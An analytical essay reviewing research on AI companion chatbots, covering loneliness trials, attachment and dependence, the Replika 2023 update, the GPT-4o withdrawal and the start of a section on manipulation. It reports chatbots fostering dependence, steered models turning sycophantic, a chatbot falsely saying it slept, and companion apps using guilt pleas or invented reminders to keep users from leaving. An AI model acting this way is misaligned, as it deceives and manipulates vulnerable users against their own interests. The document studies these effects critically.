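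On a desire theory, her wellbeing depends on whether she gets what she wants. If she wants to put her day into words every evening, she does, but if she wants somebody to care how her day went, she may not, even if the chatbot makes her feel that somebody does. If she used to want a close friend and gave up the wish because the chatbot was easier, a simple desire theory implies that giving it up solved her problem. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, though it is hard to know what those would be.

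On an objective-list theory, she is missing something important even if she feels content. On most accounts, friends care about each other, so a chatbot could be her friend only if it could care about her. The usual objection to objective-list theories is that someone has to decide what belongs on the list. A hermit who chose solitude after careful thought might reasonably resent being told that his life is going badly.

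### The experience machine

Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing you were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that we would not plug in for life, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside, such as actually having the friend.

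If Nozick is right, the woman's contentment isn't enough to show that her life is going well. But she is better placed than someone in the tank, because she knows she is talking to a chatbot. If a conversation helps her work out why she is angry with her brother, she really has worked it out. The thought experiment applies more directly to a user who wrongly believes that a chatbot loves him.

People may also refuse the machine because they don't trust it, or because they are attached to the life they have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and 46% said they would stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have wanted to leave. Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it shows only that there is more to wellbeing than pleasant experience, so relief from loneliness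 would still be worth having.

Most of the studies measure loneliness, which psychologists define as an unpleasant gap between the social contact people have and the contact they want. Loneliness matters to a hedonist because it is unpleasant, and to a desire theorist because it involves an unmet desire. It is a poorer measure for an objective-list theorist who counts friendship as good even for people who don't want it, because people can become less lonely by giving up the wish for friends. Researchers have to ask people about their contact with others, as well as their feelings, to find out whether they have friends.

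### Fifteen minutes and a week

The best evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which Julian De Freitas and three co-authors published in the Journal of Consumer Research. Their working paper, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment in which people spent fifteen minutes on a randomly assigned activity and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale:

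| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot, which ran on the now very old GPT-3, reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. However, that person was a stranger doing the same paid task, and the groups were too small to rule out a difference of several points. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube was not statistically significant.

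In another experiment, with 1,381 people, the researchers gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. It reduced loneliness by 8.7 points when it acted as a caring companion and by 2.1 points when it acted as a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. It made no significant difference when it would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. People's average ratings of how heard they felt were 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the formal assistant and 12 for the most limited version. Perceived empathy therefore seems to help people, at least for a few minutes.

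De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the benefit persisted by having people talk to the companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who completed the week with the companion, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it, and it fell during the session on all seven days.

But the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. The average of 36.6 before sessions was no better than the control group's scores, which were between 33 and 37 on the three days the paper reports. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions caring, and the advantage of those who had just finished a chat did not grow. The journal version claims only "momentary reductions", and in the Stanford Social Innovation Review the researchers also limit their claim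 to momentary feelings over a day and a week.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

A trial led by the University of British Columbia tested whether daily relief reduces loneliness over time. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Some texted another first-year student, some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. All completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

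Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Those who texted Sam ended up no less lonely than those who kept the journal, although they reported less negative mood after chatting than the journal group did after writing. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners.

Li suspects that the students missed the chance to give support in return. They responded with much more empathy to a person than to Sam, and supporting someone may help people feel that they matter. This explanation fits the results, but the trial did not test it separately. To do so, the researchers would have had to vary how much support participants gave while keeping the support they received the same.

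Another, simpler explanation is that the paired students had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, whereas nobody can meet Sam (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). The meeting may have created some trust, so the trial doesn't show that texting a complete stranger would work as well. This is a weaker objection to the broader conclusion that human contact helped more than a chatbot. A fellow student can suggest meeting for lunch, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end. If the students felt less lonely because they had gained a possible friend, that is still an advantage of people over chatbots.

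The trial is weaker evidence about badly isolated people, because most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with and a university is full of people to meet. Dunn herself says chatbots might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. With roughly a hundred students in each group, the trial could also have missed a small benefit or harm from Sam.

### Four weeks of daily conversations

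Fang and colleagues ran a month-long trial of ChatGPT with OpenAI. They randomly assigned the subject of people's conversations and whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one.

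In March 2025, the researchers reported that people who used the chatbot by voice were less lonely at the end than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they used it each day. This adjustment can mislead because the voice itself affected how long people used the chatbot. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.2 minutes. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen on the chatbot, while someone who talked to the expressive voice for that long was typical of their group. Comparing the two loses part of the benefit of random assignment.

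The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Its main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever group they were in.

That finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy use. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and that 100 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup during the month, which raises their loneliness by half a point. Sixty of them start using the chatbot heavily because they want to talk about the breakup, while only 90 of the other 900 participants become heavy users. Then 40% of the heavy users have had a breakup, compared with about 5% of the light users. Loneliness rises by an average of 0.20 points among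 heavy users and 0.02 among light users, even though the chatbot has no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as the researchers did, is not enough to rule this out, because the two groups could have been equally lonely on the first day.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared chatbot use with a control group and found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. People who wanted social connection more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

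A much larger French experiment, with 12,365 adults according to Fortune (2026), did find harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction, and left people objectively more isolated. Yet Fortune reports that participants found the conversations pleasant.

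This experiment provides the strongest evidence so far that confiding in a chatbot can make people lonelier, because the researchers chose at random who was asked to do it. *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026) also set out the analysis in advance, which made it harder for them to pick out whichever outcomes looked worst. But an experiment of this size can detect differences of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so a statistically clear effect may still be small for most people.

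It is also uncertain how much of the harm came from the AI. The control group had no comparable daily task, and someone who has to discuss their personal life every day for a month may start to notice what is missing from it. A third group that wrote in a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection. The Canadian trial had such a group, and chatbot users did no worse than diary writers. That result is compatible with a small harm from the chatbot, and also with daily reflection doing people little good, with or without a chatbot.

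### Twelve months

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year to find out whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

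Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict less connection.

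The results suggest a vicious circle on only one of the two measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes this to social connection being a more stable part of how people see themselves, which a chatbot should affect less than passing feelings of isolation. That is reasonable, but a single question is also less reliable than a longer scale, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

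The order of events is stronger evidence of cause than a single survey could provide, but something else could explain both changes. If a marriage slowly deteriorates, for example, a husband might turn to a chatbot in spring and feel isolated by autumn, whatever the chatbot does. The researchers asked about breakups, moves and other major events, and these did not predict greater chatbot use. This makes such explanations somewhat less likely, though a marriage can deteriorate for years without any event a survey would record.

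A study of Replika users has the same difficulty. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a comparison of nearly 2,000 users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Their posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar people who did not use it. But the 18 AI companion users interviewed often said they had turned to the AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot fully correct for this if the trouble began shortly before they installed the app.

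### Users with few people to confide in

Companion chatbots would be most valuable if they helped people who have few others to talk to. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. They asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters, and combined the answers to six questions on subjects such as life satisfaction and loneliness into a measure of wellbeing.

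People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who did so reported lower wellbeing than other users. Having few confidants probably explains part of this gap. The gap was 0.48 in a model that left out the number of confidants and 0.22 in one that included it, though the two models also differed in other ways.

The gap was about the same for people with many confidants as for people with few. The survey therefore provides no evidence that chatbot companionship makes up for a lack of friends, or that it is worse for people who lack them. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than this result. The article also reports that intense chatbot use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks.

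In the researchers' preprint, by contrast, more intense use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing, and this link was stronger among people with fewer confidants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends. It could equally mean that heavy use partly compensates for not having them, because either effect would narrow the gap in wellbeing between heavy users with many friends and heavy users with few. We can't tell which is right from a survey taken at one time. The intensity scale also included how emotionally connected people felt to their chatbots, so it measured more than time spent.

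Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who were more willing to disclose personal matters had lower wellbeing. In human relationships, disclosure usually goes with higher wellbeing. About 18% of the most revealing conversations that users shared with the researchers concerned suicidal thoughts, and 61% concerned emotional distress. People who are already struggling have more distress to disclose, so disclosure may not have caused their lower wellbeing.

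### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compare chatbots with different things. In the fifteen-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people were 6.8 points less lonely after talking to the AI than before. The benefit was 11.7 points compared with doing nothing, which made people lonelier, and there was no benefit compared with talking to a stranger. The right comparison for a particular user is whatever that person would otherwise have done. For the bereaved woman, that may be lying awake at two in the morning or calling her brother at seven in the evening.

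The studies also differ in whether participants chose to use a chatbot. Surveys of people who already use companions include many who started because they were unhappy, which makes the chatbot look worse than it is. Trials avoid this problem by assigning people to use chatbots, but some of those people might never have chosen to confide in one. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the AI's advantage in perceived empathy appeared almost entirely among people who had chosen to talk to an AI. If the same is true of loneliness, the French results could underestimate how much chatbots help willing users. But willing users may also be the ones who come to rely on a chatbot most, in which case the results would overestimate how much it helps them.

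De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness directly after a conversation, while the Canadian trial measured it after two weeks. The timing also matters because a chatbot can improve someone's mood every evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine if you are starving and have nothing else, but not as the basis of a diet.

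Chatbots could do lasting harm if they displaced human contact. The best evidence for this comes from the French experiment, where people became objectively more isolated and felt lonelier. In the trial with OpenAI, heavier users also socialised less, and participants became somewhat less inclined to take personal issues to a human.

Lost time is unlikely to be the main reason, at least in the trial with OpenAI, where people talked to ChatGPT for an average of about five minutes a day. More plausibly, chatbots weaken the motive to seek company. Loneliness is unpleasant, somewhat like hunger, and pushes people to relieve it. Someone whose loneliness eases every evening may never call anyone. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the Aalto researchers, suggests that a companion's unfailing support also makes human relationships seem more demanding by comparison, since friends are unpredictable and require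 effort.

Other evidence counts against the idea that chatbots generally displace human contact. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on people's relationships after three weeks, and chatbot use did not predict a loss of social connection in the twelve-month study. People were also talking to each other less before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's article reports an analysis of recordings from 22 studies, in which the average number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. A decline in human contact among chatbot users might therefore have happened anyway, so researchers need a control group to tell whether chatbots caused it.

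A chatbot can even lead to more human contact. The same article describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them used an AI to prepare for it, and the others talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks this was mainly because they had worked out how to start it. If the chatbot helps the woman find an opening sentence, she may ring her brother, but if it lets her go over the quarrel every night until she feels better, she may no longer see a reason to.

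## Attachment and dependence

Heavy use of a chatbot, reliance, attachment, dependence and addiction can occur separately, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Suppose a woman whose father died talks to a chatbot every night and no longer rings her brother. A worried neighbour might call her addicted, but the neighbour knows only that she uses it a lot.

### From use to addiction

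*Use* is how often and how long someone talks to a chatbot, whatever the reason. *Reliance* depends on what the person uses it for. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and help in managing their feelings. They see nothing inherently wrong with it, but consider it overreliance when it is compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces someone's autonomy.

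*Attachment* is a bond with a particular person, animal or thing that someone turns to for safety and comfort. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four markers psychologists use to identify it. Attached people try to stay close to the other, suffer when apart (separation distress), seek the other out when upset, and gain enough security from the relationship to do other things. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though the evidence is weakest for the last. He expects these attachments to be unusually strong because a companion is always available, like a pet, and also seems to understand what its user tells it, like a person.

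*Dependence* is continued reliance that a person finds hard to reduce even when it brings little benefit or some harm. *Addiction* is more severe. The psychologist Mark Griffiths described six components, which Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply to chatbots in *Frictionless Love*: the activity dominates the person's life (salience), they use it to change their mood, they need more and more of it (tolerance), they feel bad without it (withdrawal), it causes conflict with other parts of their life, and they relapse after trying to stop. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) review 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared, and caution that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on an AI companion as a clinical disorder.

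### A diary, a friend and a gambling machine

Suppose a man writes in a diary every evening because it calms him. He relies on it, but if he leaves it at home on holiday and hardly notices, he isn't dependent on it. He might be sorry to lose the old volumes, but he could write tomorrow's entry in any notebook.

A person may show all four markers of attachment to a close friend. He would find it very hard to stop seeing her and would grieve if she died, but neither makes him dependent in the sense defined here, because the friendship does him good. Difficulty in giving something up therefore does not by itself distinguish dependence from love. We also have to know whether the relationship benefits the person, and that depends partly on which account of wellbeing is right.

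A gambler can be dependent on gambling machines without being attached to any particular one. He may hate the machine on which he loses his rent, and if the casino replaced it with an identical one, he would play that instead without missing the old one.

A chatbot can resemble any of the three. The bereaved woman might use it like a diary, typing out her day and then closing the laptop. She might miss one particular companion as she would miss a friend, or she might keep typing at three in the morning although she no longer enjoys it. The comparison with a friend is imperfect. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with companions have no natural endpoint. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) observe in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that users can lose a companion because its maker goes bankrupt or because they can no longer pay the subscription.

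Nguyen and colleagues looked separately for overreliance and harm in 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. A single such behaviour is weak evidence of overreliance, and some harm does not appear in transcripts. About half of the donated histories with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show that someone has trouble stopping.

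### Varying how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

In the most informative experiment on attachment, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and followed those users for a month. They controlled the chatbot's behavior by adding a list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's researchers had done when they steered Claude with the "loving" vector.

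To find the vector, the researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. A multiplier from −1 to +1 sets how much of the vector is added or subtracted, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. Suppose the layer had only two activations, 2.0 and 1.0, and the vector was 0.4 and −0.2. The activations would become 2.4 and 0.8 at +1, 2.2 and 0.9 at +0.5, and 1.6 and 1.2 at −1.

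Written instructions could also have made the model warmer or colder, but participants can undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. In simulated attempts, models that relied on instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of its effects on people may come from flattery rather than relationship-seeking.

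In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. The table compares the positive doses with the negative ones in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

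| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Wanting to consult the AI and acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, at a moderate dose (+0.5), while the full dose put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at about +0.28, more than halfway from neutral to +0.5.

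A month with a relationship-seeking model brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. This compares two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from chatbots in general. In a rough comparison with people who had only one session, those who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up with about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics did slightly better. But the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

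### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and *wanting*, the motivation to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. Someone who has smoked for thirty years may crave each cigarette but enjoy hardly any of them. If people want a chatbot more while liking it less, that would be an early sign of the same pattern.

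The measure of liking was how engaging and likeable people found the model, and the main measure of wanting was how sad they were when each week's conversations ended. This sadness rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. Meanwhile, these models lost some of their appeal.

The relationship-seeking models lost only a little of their appeal. Ratings of how engaging they were fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the month. The gap between them and the colder models narrowed from 11 points to 4, and about half of that change came from people rating the colder models higher. The increase in sadness is also uncertain evidence of wanting, because it came mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it. The greater interest in future AI companionship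 is better evidence of wanting, and a single session did not produce it.

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once for the same pay. In the four-week trial, 44% stayed to say goodbye. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, which suggests that politeness alone doesn't explain it. But people who had used the coldest model also said goodbye fairly often, so on average the goodbye rates for relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly.

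Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell were classed as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into this group. The difference was larger, at one more in every 11, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The comparison between groups is useful, but the 23.0% does not measure the share of users who become dependent, because even a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking put someone in this group.

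### Whether fading pleasure is a sign of dependence

In a good marriage, the excitement of the first months can fade while the couple become more attached, and nobody thinks either needs treatment. So a fall in pleasure and a rise in attachment aren't enough to show dependence.

Kirk and colleagues accept this, but reply that a healthy relationship provides something else as it matures. In their trial, people became more reluctant to part with the chatbot even as their sense of being connected to it and understood by it fell by about 1.7 points a week. The decline was faster with relationship-seeking models, and psychosocial health did not improve to make up for it.

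This reply is partly convincing because it identifies something that should differ between a deepening friendship and a habit. But users of the relationship-seeking models still felt considerably more understood, on average, than users of the colder ones. A month of assigned ten-minute chats is also a short time for comparing a chatbot with a marriage, and many good marriages include a month when both partners feel less understood.

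The trial also does not test half of the definition of dependence, because no participant had to try to cut down. The researchers decided how often people talked to the chatbot and paid them for it. To test for dependence, they could have given participants free access afterwards, asked how much they wanted to use the chatbot, and recorded whether they kept to that amount.

Kirk and colleagues themselves see limits to the comparison with addiction. With drugs and gambling, a larger dose usually makes dependence worse, but in their study the highest dose reduced attachment. Severe addiction also involves carrying on despite serious harm, and most of their participants came to no serious harm. They think a better model may be displacement, in which a habit takes time from healthier activities, though they warn that vulnerable users may be harmed directly.

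### Replika's change in 2023

When an AI companion changes without warning, its users' reactions show how attached they were. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before answered "let's change the subject". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recounts that users called them "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February get their old companions back.

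*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts stayed high for nearly a month, and no such rise occurred at the same time in 2022. Software classified more of the posts after the update as sad than as angry, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the update upset people who post in these forums, but weaker evidence of grief, because customers who lose a feature they have paid for are also likely to complain.

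To separate mourning from disappointment, the researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things. Users rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about equally disappointed at losing their Replika, their favourite app or their car, so mourning seems to be a separate reaction. In another survey, 101 users rated their Replika as closer than a close friend but less close than a close relative. Both surveys recruited participants through Replika's online communities, whose members are probably much more devoted than the average user.

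### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT, which it had not designed as a companion. On 6–7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests under the hashtag #Keep4o, it reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

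*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the hashtag's first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work; some did both. Many also objected to having no say in the change. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write for effect on social media, so the percentages describe the protest rather than ChatGPT's users as a whole.

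Some users tried to move their companions to GPT-5 by writing instructions that described the old personality. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked for some, while one user who couldn't do it wrote of grieving because "they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5". People who reject a newer model because it isn't the same one are showing attachment, whereas a gambler would accept a replacement slot machine.

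On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models offered more control over warmth and tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be half a million people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the withdrawal went ahead, though developers could still build on the model. By then, some users were making their own versions of it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

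De Freitas summarises a 2026 study he co-authored that compares users' reactions on Reddit to the Replika change and the arrival of GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described their companion as completely lost. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health in their posts. The researchers also surveyed ChatGPT users, who ranked it below all their human relationships. Attachment therefore depends on how people relate to a chatbot as well as on the product, but it seems much more common and intense with a product designed for it.

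These reactions show that a company can hurt attached users by changing a product suddenly, even if the change is justified. Their grief isn't evidence that the relationships were bad for them, since people also grieve for friends who did them only good.

### Users and roles at greatest risk

A chatbot's role in someone's life may affect the risk of dependence. Agarwal and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with AI companions. The model assigned the chatbot in each interaction one of ten roles, such as friend, romantic partner or coach, and checked for signs of Griffiths's six components of addiction.

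The chatbot dominated the user's thoughts or routines most often when it acted as a soulmate (32% of interactions) or a romantic partner (29%). But disruption to the user's work, relationships or goals was more common with coaches (25%), guardians who warn users away from harm (19%) and friends (17%). A regulator who restricted only romantic companions might therefore miss many of the users who experienced this disruption.

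These figures are rough. The language model counted one post, about blushing at work after sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito, as showing two signs of addiction, salience and mood modification. By that standard, most people who have fallen in love would show both signs, and anyone who finds a diary calming would show mood modification. The result for coaches may also reflect what people write about. People who use a chatbot as a coach tell it about their jobs and goals, so their posts about it are more likely to mention that these are going badly.

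Reliance seems to depend more on what people discuss than on how warmly the chatbot behaves. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with discussing politics, over three times the effect of a relationship-seeking model. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is better evidence than the Reddit posts. Giving the chatbot memory of past conversations made little difference to attachment.

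A relationship with an AI companion can help someone and also be hard to leave. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults. Participants said these relationships had made them feel better and taught them social skills, and some had become more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. But they also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said it left them less interested in dating people. Six of the 16 had ended their relationships. The interviews can't show how common these experiences are, because the participants were a small group of volunteers.

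There is less evidence about who is most at risk. De Freitas suggests people are more likely to become attached to a chatbot when those close to them are unreliable. He also expects adolescents to be vulnerable, because their social sensitivity develops before their self-control, as well as old people who have lost relatives or pets, because they have fewer others to care for. These are reasonable predictions from attachment theory, but the four-week trial, the donated conversations and the interviews about AI romance all involved adults, so they can't show whether teenagers become dependent more easily.

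## Manipulation, deception and exploitation

Critics often accuse companion apps of deceiving, manipulating and exploiting people all at once. Each charge needs its own evidence, because each wrong can occur without the other two.

### Three separate wrongs

To *deceive* someone is to cause them to believe something false. To *manipulate* someone is to influence them by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. To *exploit* someone is to take unfair advantage of their vulnerability for one's own gain.

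Suppose the woman whose father died asks her chatbot how it slept, and it replies that it slept well. If she believes this, the chatbot has deceived her, but the false belief doesn't affect her decisions and nobody profits from it.

Suppose a charity provides the chatbot for free, and it nags her about her brother every evening until she rings him just to make it stop. The nagging is manipulative even if every word is true and the charity gains nothing.

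Finally, suppose a company announces a tenfold rise in the price of her companion, because it knows from her messages that she can't bear to lose it. She reads the announcement, understands the reason and pays. The company has neither lied to her nor clouded her judgement, but most people would say it has exploited her.

Deception can make manipulation and exploitation easier. A user who falsely believes that a chatbot misses her will feel guilty more readily, and may pay more to keep it. But a remedy for one of these wrongs may not address the others. A notice that she is talking to an AI might correct her false belief, but it would not change the price.

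### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. This differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the other person can examine, and from coercion, which openly removes the alternatives. On this account, deception is a kind of manipulation because it steers someone covertly by planting a false belief.

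The definition fits an app that secretly learns when a user is loneliest and sends offers at those times. It fits guilt trips and nagging less well, because the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. That explanation seems wrong for nagging, which works because the target notices it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarises a different account by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement.

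Suppose the bereaved woman decides at midnight to go to sleep, and the chatbot writes that it will be lonely without her. The chatbot makes this plea openly. But if it can't be lonely, her guilt is misplaced, and if she stays up although she thinks she should sleep, she is acting against her own judgement. Noggle's account therefore explains why the plea is manipulative better than Susser and colleagues' account does. It has trouble with a user who stays for one more message out of politeness, because she may not be making a mistake.

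Noggle's account also explains why the same words can be innocent in one conversation and manipulative in another. A chatbot that says "Before you go, one more thing" is being helpful if the user asked for a reminder about the dentist. If it has nothing to tell her, it has tricked her into expecting something.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The best evidence that companion apps manipulate people concerns the moment a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in about 12% of conversations with two newer ones, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives an app the chance to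 respond.

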